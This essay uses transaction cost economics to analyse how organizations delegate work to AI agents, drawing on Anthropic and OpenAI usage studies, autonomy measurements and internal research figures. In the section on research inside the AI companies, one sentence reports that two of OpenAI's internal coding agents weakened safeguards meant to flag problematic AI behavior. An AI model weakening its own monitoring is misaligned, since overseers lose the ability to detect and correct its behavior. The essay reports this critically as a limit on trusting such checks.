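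This is only weak evidence for the prediction, because common tasks would dominate the data even if people delegated rare tasks more readily. Suppose a company writes 1,000 emails and 100 contracts a month, and agents draft 100 of the emails and 50 of the contracts. The supplier sees twice as many emails as contracts, even though the company delegates only 10% of its emails and 50% of its contracts. The API figures are somewhat better evidence, because connecting a model to a company's software has a setup cost that only repeated use can recover.

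*The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* cites a study of more than 129,000 public software projects on GitHub, which found that 16–23% had adopted coding agents within months of the agents' release. The adopters included established organizations and projects of every age. A project counts as an adopter whether an agent wrote one function or most of the program, so these figures don't show how much work was handed to agents.

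Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) covers use in February 2026. According to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening*, the collaborative share of chat app conversations rose from 52% to 53% between November and February, while automated use through the API fell sharply. PPC Land attributes the drop to a change in how the report classifies workflows, so the drop does not show that businesses took work back from agents.

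### How people and agents divide the decisions

The most detailed evidence on how people work with an agent comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The company's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 interactive sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the important decisions in each session and judged whether the person or Claude had made each one. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished, while execution decisions covered which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

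People made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. In Coase's terms, this resembles hiring a contractor, because the person specifies the result and leaves the method to the agent. But a typical session had about four rounds, each with one instruction followed by around ten actions from Claude. After any round, the person could change the goal without renegotiating a price, as an employer can.

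Claude took about 8 actions per instruction when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. The subordinate mapping predicts that people will keep more control when requirements are likely to change. The study did not measure how likely requirements were to change, so its results do not show whether uncertainty or personal preference led some users to keep control.

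The study also left out sessions that ran without a person, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity, so its figures probably overstate how much people steer agents overall.

### Whether specific knowledge keeps work with people

The classifier also rated how well each person seemed to know the task. One of Anthropic's examples of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce. Some of this knowledge is general accounting, and some probably applies to only one company.

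Experts delegated more with each instruction than novices did. An expert's instruction led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for a novice's. The difference remained when the researchers compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, occupation and model family. This supports the subordinate mapping, in which the person who knows the work directs the agent. If agents were like contractors, experts would tend to do the work themselves.

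Sessions with users rated intermediate or higher ended in verified success, such as code that passed its tests, 28–33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. Programming experience mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, the rate was 34% for people in software jobs and 29% for people in other jobs. Claude apparently supplied much of the general skill, while users supplied knowledge of the problem.

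However, the classifier judged expertise and success from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make its user look like a novice. The data also include only people who chose to use an agent, which leaves out experts who decided to do the work alone.

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to samples of their sessions. People with at least 15 years of experience estimated the share of their tasks that AI could do at about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned work that requires judgment, awareness of context and reasoning about a particular situation. The most experienced were especially likely to mention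 building trust and managing people.

These answers fit the prediction about specificity, but they are about what AI could do, not what people would hand over. Experienced workers may also have harder jobs, whether or not their knowledge is useful elsewhere. A better survey question would be how much of their expertise they could use at another employer.

Just over half of the respondents hoped that AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs. Tedious work is usually frequent, so this seems to fit the prediction about frequency. But someone who hates filling in expense reports may want an agent to do it even if that costs the company more, and boredom isn't a cost in the theory. The respondents were also unrepresentative of American workers, since about 30% worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% nationally, and only 12% were women.

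### How much freedom users give agents

The June report also rated how much Claude decided in each conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5. Calculations and translations scored lowest, while apps, games and presentations scored highest. This seems to contradict the contractor mapping, since users left the most decisions to Claude where their instructions were least complete.

The scale comes closer to measuring how much the instruction left open than how much work the person handed over. A translation, for example, leaves few choices to make. If an employee has Claude translate a contract and sends the result to a customer without reading it, the conversation will get a low score even though she delegated the whole task.

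In the report's comparison of Anthropic's products, Claude had on average 0.37 points more autonomy in Claude Code than in the chat app and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating the same tasks more fully in Claude Code. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post had 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that did so had a single instruction.

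A blog post is no easier to check in one product than in the other, so the difference probably has more to do with the product, the users or their habits. Model quality explains only part of it, because the difference was still 0.26 points among conversations that used Sonnet, one of Anthropic's cheaper models. Transaction costs could contribute, because Claude Code usually works in a folder of the user's files, while chat users often have to paste in background information.

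Users have also given agents more freedom over time. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces an earlier Anthropic study of the company's own staff from August to December 2025. Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Among all users, the longest 0.1% of runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months, according to a summary, *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*. Runs this rare are weak evidence about ordinary use.

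The length of these runs increased smoothly instead of jumping when Anthropic released a new model. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* takes this as a sign that existing models could already work with more autonomy than users gave them. If so, capability was not the only limit on delegation. Users may have needed time to learn which results to check, and that time is a transaction cost, or they may have been slow to change their habits.

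In the same study, new users let Claude take every action without asking for approval in roughly 20% of their sessions. Experienced users did so in over 40% of theirs, but they also interrupted Claude more often. This suggests that they stopped approving each step and supervised Claude more generally, as the subordinate mapping would predict. Inattention could explain the increase in automatic approval, as it might for the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues, but not the additional interruptions. Some of the difference between new and experienced users may also arise because people who had poor results stopped using Claude Code before they became experienced. Following the same users over time would show how much of it came from learning.

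### Research inside OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies delegate more of their work to agents than most organizations do, and they have begun to publish figures on this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) classified the text that coding agents produced for the company's researchers by stage of research. In January, most of the text was code for experiments and infrastructure. By August, use had grown at every stage, especially for technical help and for monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share.

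Transaction cost economics offers a reason for people to do the planning themselves, because a decision about what to study is uncertain and its quality may not be apparent for months. But planning would make up a small share of the text even if agents did all of it. If choosing a project takes 500 words and building it takes 50,000, planning accounts for only about 1%. OpenAI's statement that people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue is more direct evidence that people do the planning.

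Over six months, researchers had to help agents at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The instructions for longer tasks probably have more gaps, so this fits the subordinate mapping, though agents may also just be worse at longer tasks. OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome its AI classifier could not determine. Those were probably the hardest to measure, and the theory's predictions about them are the most interesting.

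OpenAI published newer figures in November, in a follow-up called *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. They are estimates of how often agents finished a task without human intervention, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

| Task | Period | Success without intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August–October | 79% |
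| Writing code to run models for users | August–October | 25% |
| Tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | March | 23% |
| | October | 46% |
| Tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | March | 13% |
| | October | 35% |

Measurement difficulty is a poor explanation for the gap between the top two rows. A company can time the code that runs its models and compare the outputs with the correct ones, but it may discover much later that an agent missed a problem in a training run. Agents probably do worse on this code because it is hard to write. The theory also predicts which tasks agents receive, whereas a success rate measures how well they do those tasks.

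OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, which could have a large effect on the success rate. For example, if agents succeed at 60% of well-specified tasks and 10% of vague ones, increasing the share of well-specified tasks from 26% to 72% would raise the overall success rate from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. Such a change would support the theory, because researchers would have learned which tasks suit an agent. OpenAI could measure the effect of this change by giving its current agents the tasks from March.

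Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies disclose how much of their research AI carries out and how well they oversee it. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a broad instruction under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by how long they take people and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

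By definition, the figure covers only supervised delegation, so it does not measure how much work Claude did when people checked only the result. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer kept control of the step that could affect other people's work.

Transaction costs are unlikely to explain most of the increase from under 1% to 26%. Anthropic's research did not become much less specific or easier to check in six months, but its models improved quickly. The research organization METR estimated that the models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The theory may still help explain which tasks moved to Claude first, but the published total does not show which ones those were.

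The work people keep for themselves is changing too. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers criticized agents' judgment and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they examined. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped generate key insights about training. If people had kept this work only because ideas are hard to evaluate, a better model should have made little difference.

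Price is another reason not to generalize from these companies. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent usage a day at list prices, and one in ten used at least $23,000 worth. OpenAI runs its own models, so its costs are different from those of a company that pays list prices. Such a company might delegate much less.

The companies also have unusual access to their agents' logs, which should favor delegation under the mapping that treats agents as subordinates. But EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. An organization that lets agents work on its monitoring software cannot treat that software as an independent check on them.

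### Why software is the hard case

Agents are most widely used for programming. About 56% of the Claude Code sessions in Anthropic's study consisted of writing, fixing or testing code, or of coordinating agents and automated processes. The contractor mapping predicts that companies will be slow to delegate work on their software, because it is among their most specific assets. A company's software follows the company's own rules, depends on its other systems and may be nearly worthless to anyone else. A new programmer can need months to understand it.

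One explanation is that much of the specific knowledge is already in writing. An agent can read the program, its tests and the record of earlier changes, whereas much of what a bookkeeper knows may exist only in her head. At OpenAI, for example, researchers now ask for less human help with the company's internal infrastructure, and one team has stopped holding office hours for such questions.

Changes to software are also easier to check and undo than most work. A programmer can run tests, compare two versions line by line and restore the old one. In transaction cost economics, low measurement costs may outweigh high asset specificity.

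Anthropic found that between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent deploying, configuring and monitoring software rose from 14% to 21%, while the share spent fixing code fell from 33% to 19%. Data analysis and writing, which are often harder to test than code, roughly doubled to 20%. Delegation therefore grew fastest outside the tasks that are safest according to the theory. The growth in work that affects running systems also suggests that reversibility was not the most important factor. However, these are shares of sessions, and people may have approved the risky steps themselves.

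A simpler explanation for this growth is that AI agents have become more capable, but capability is hard to separate from ease of checking. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies have deliberately targeted these fields, where a computer can easily check answers, so developers can train models on millions of problems and reward correct solutions automatically.

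Easy checking can lead to delegation in two ways. It reduces what the deployer spends on examining the work, as transaction cost economics predicts. It also makes it easier for the supplier to train a capable model, which is outside the theory. A correlation between how easy tasks are to check and how often they are delegated could therefore come entirely from better training, even if no deployer considered the cost of checking.

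Other predictors have the same problem. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* observes that language models do best on well-specified, modular tasks that resemble their training data, and worse on tasks that have ambiguous requirements or demand deep knowledge of a field. An organization that simply gave agents whatever they did well would therefore appear to follow transaction cost economics.

Scientific software partly avoids this problem, because an agent can use the same programming skill on work whose results are harder to judge. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a report by OpenAI and academic partners on using agents to update and speed up aging research programs. Much of the human work shifted from writing code to verifying results. A test can show that a program runs faster, but a scientist still has to decide whether its answer makes scientific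 sense. The prediction about measurement implies this division of labor, but the agents were also poor judges of the science, so their limited ability could explain it too.

Organizations may also delegate because they overestimate the benefit. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites a randomized trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on mature software projects with and without AI. They expected AI to make them 24% faster, but it made them 19% slower. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current agents. But it shows that people can misjudge how much time a tool saves them. When they do, their choices show what they believe about an agent, not necessarily which arrangement costs less.

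### Data that would separate the explanations

A better study would start with a list of an organization's tasks, including the ones that people still do. Outside experts would rate each task on the theory's four predictors without knowing who does it. Researchers would separately test how well an agent does each task, then estimate an equation such as:

log[P / (1 − P)] = β₀ + β₁S + β₂U + β₃SU + β₄M + β₅F + γA + δX

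P is the probability that the organization gives the task to an agent. S is how much the task depends on knowledge of the organization, U is how likely its requirements are to change, M is how hard its results are to measure, and F is how often it recurs. A is the agent's success rate in the test, and X stands for price, legal limits and the tools the team already uses.

The contractor mapping predicts that β₁, β₃ and β₄ are negative. The subordinate mapping predicts that they are close to zero in this equation but positive in a second one, which would estimate how closely people supervise the tasks they delegate. Both mappings predict that β₅ is positive. If only γ were large, organizations would simply be delegating what agents do well.

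The main difficulty is measuring A for the tasks that matter most. Kirgis and colleagues needed days of expert work to judge a single research paper, and an organization has many tasks of this kind. If researchers left these tasks out, as OpenAI did with uncertain outcomes, they could not properly test the prediction about measurement.

An experiment could avoid part of this problem by making an agent's work easier to check without changing the agent. A company could give half of its teams, chosen at random, a program that detects errors in agents' reports. If those teams then delegated more reports, easier checking would be the likely reason, because both groups would have equally capable agents. This would resemble Baker and Hubbard's study of trucking, but with random assignment. The company could test specificity in the same way by giving some teams written notes on its customers and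 procedures.

Events outside a company's control can also help show what has held delegation back. A new model immediately changes what agents can do but doesn't change the work, so a sudden rise in delegation after its release would suggest that limited capability had been the obstacle. Utah's prescribing pilots changed what the law allowed without making acne easier to treat or prescriptions easier to renew. Comparing the pilots with clinics in a state that kept its old rules could show how much of the delay in delegating medical work came from regulation.
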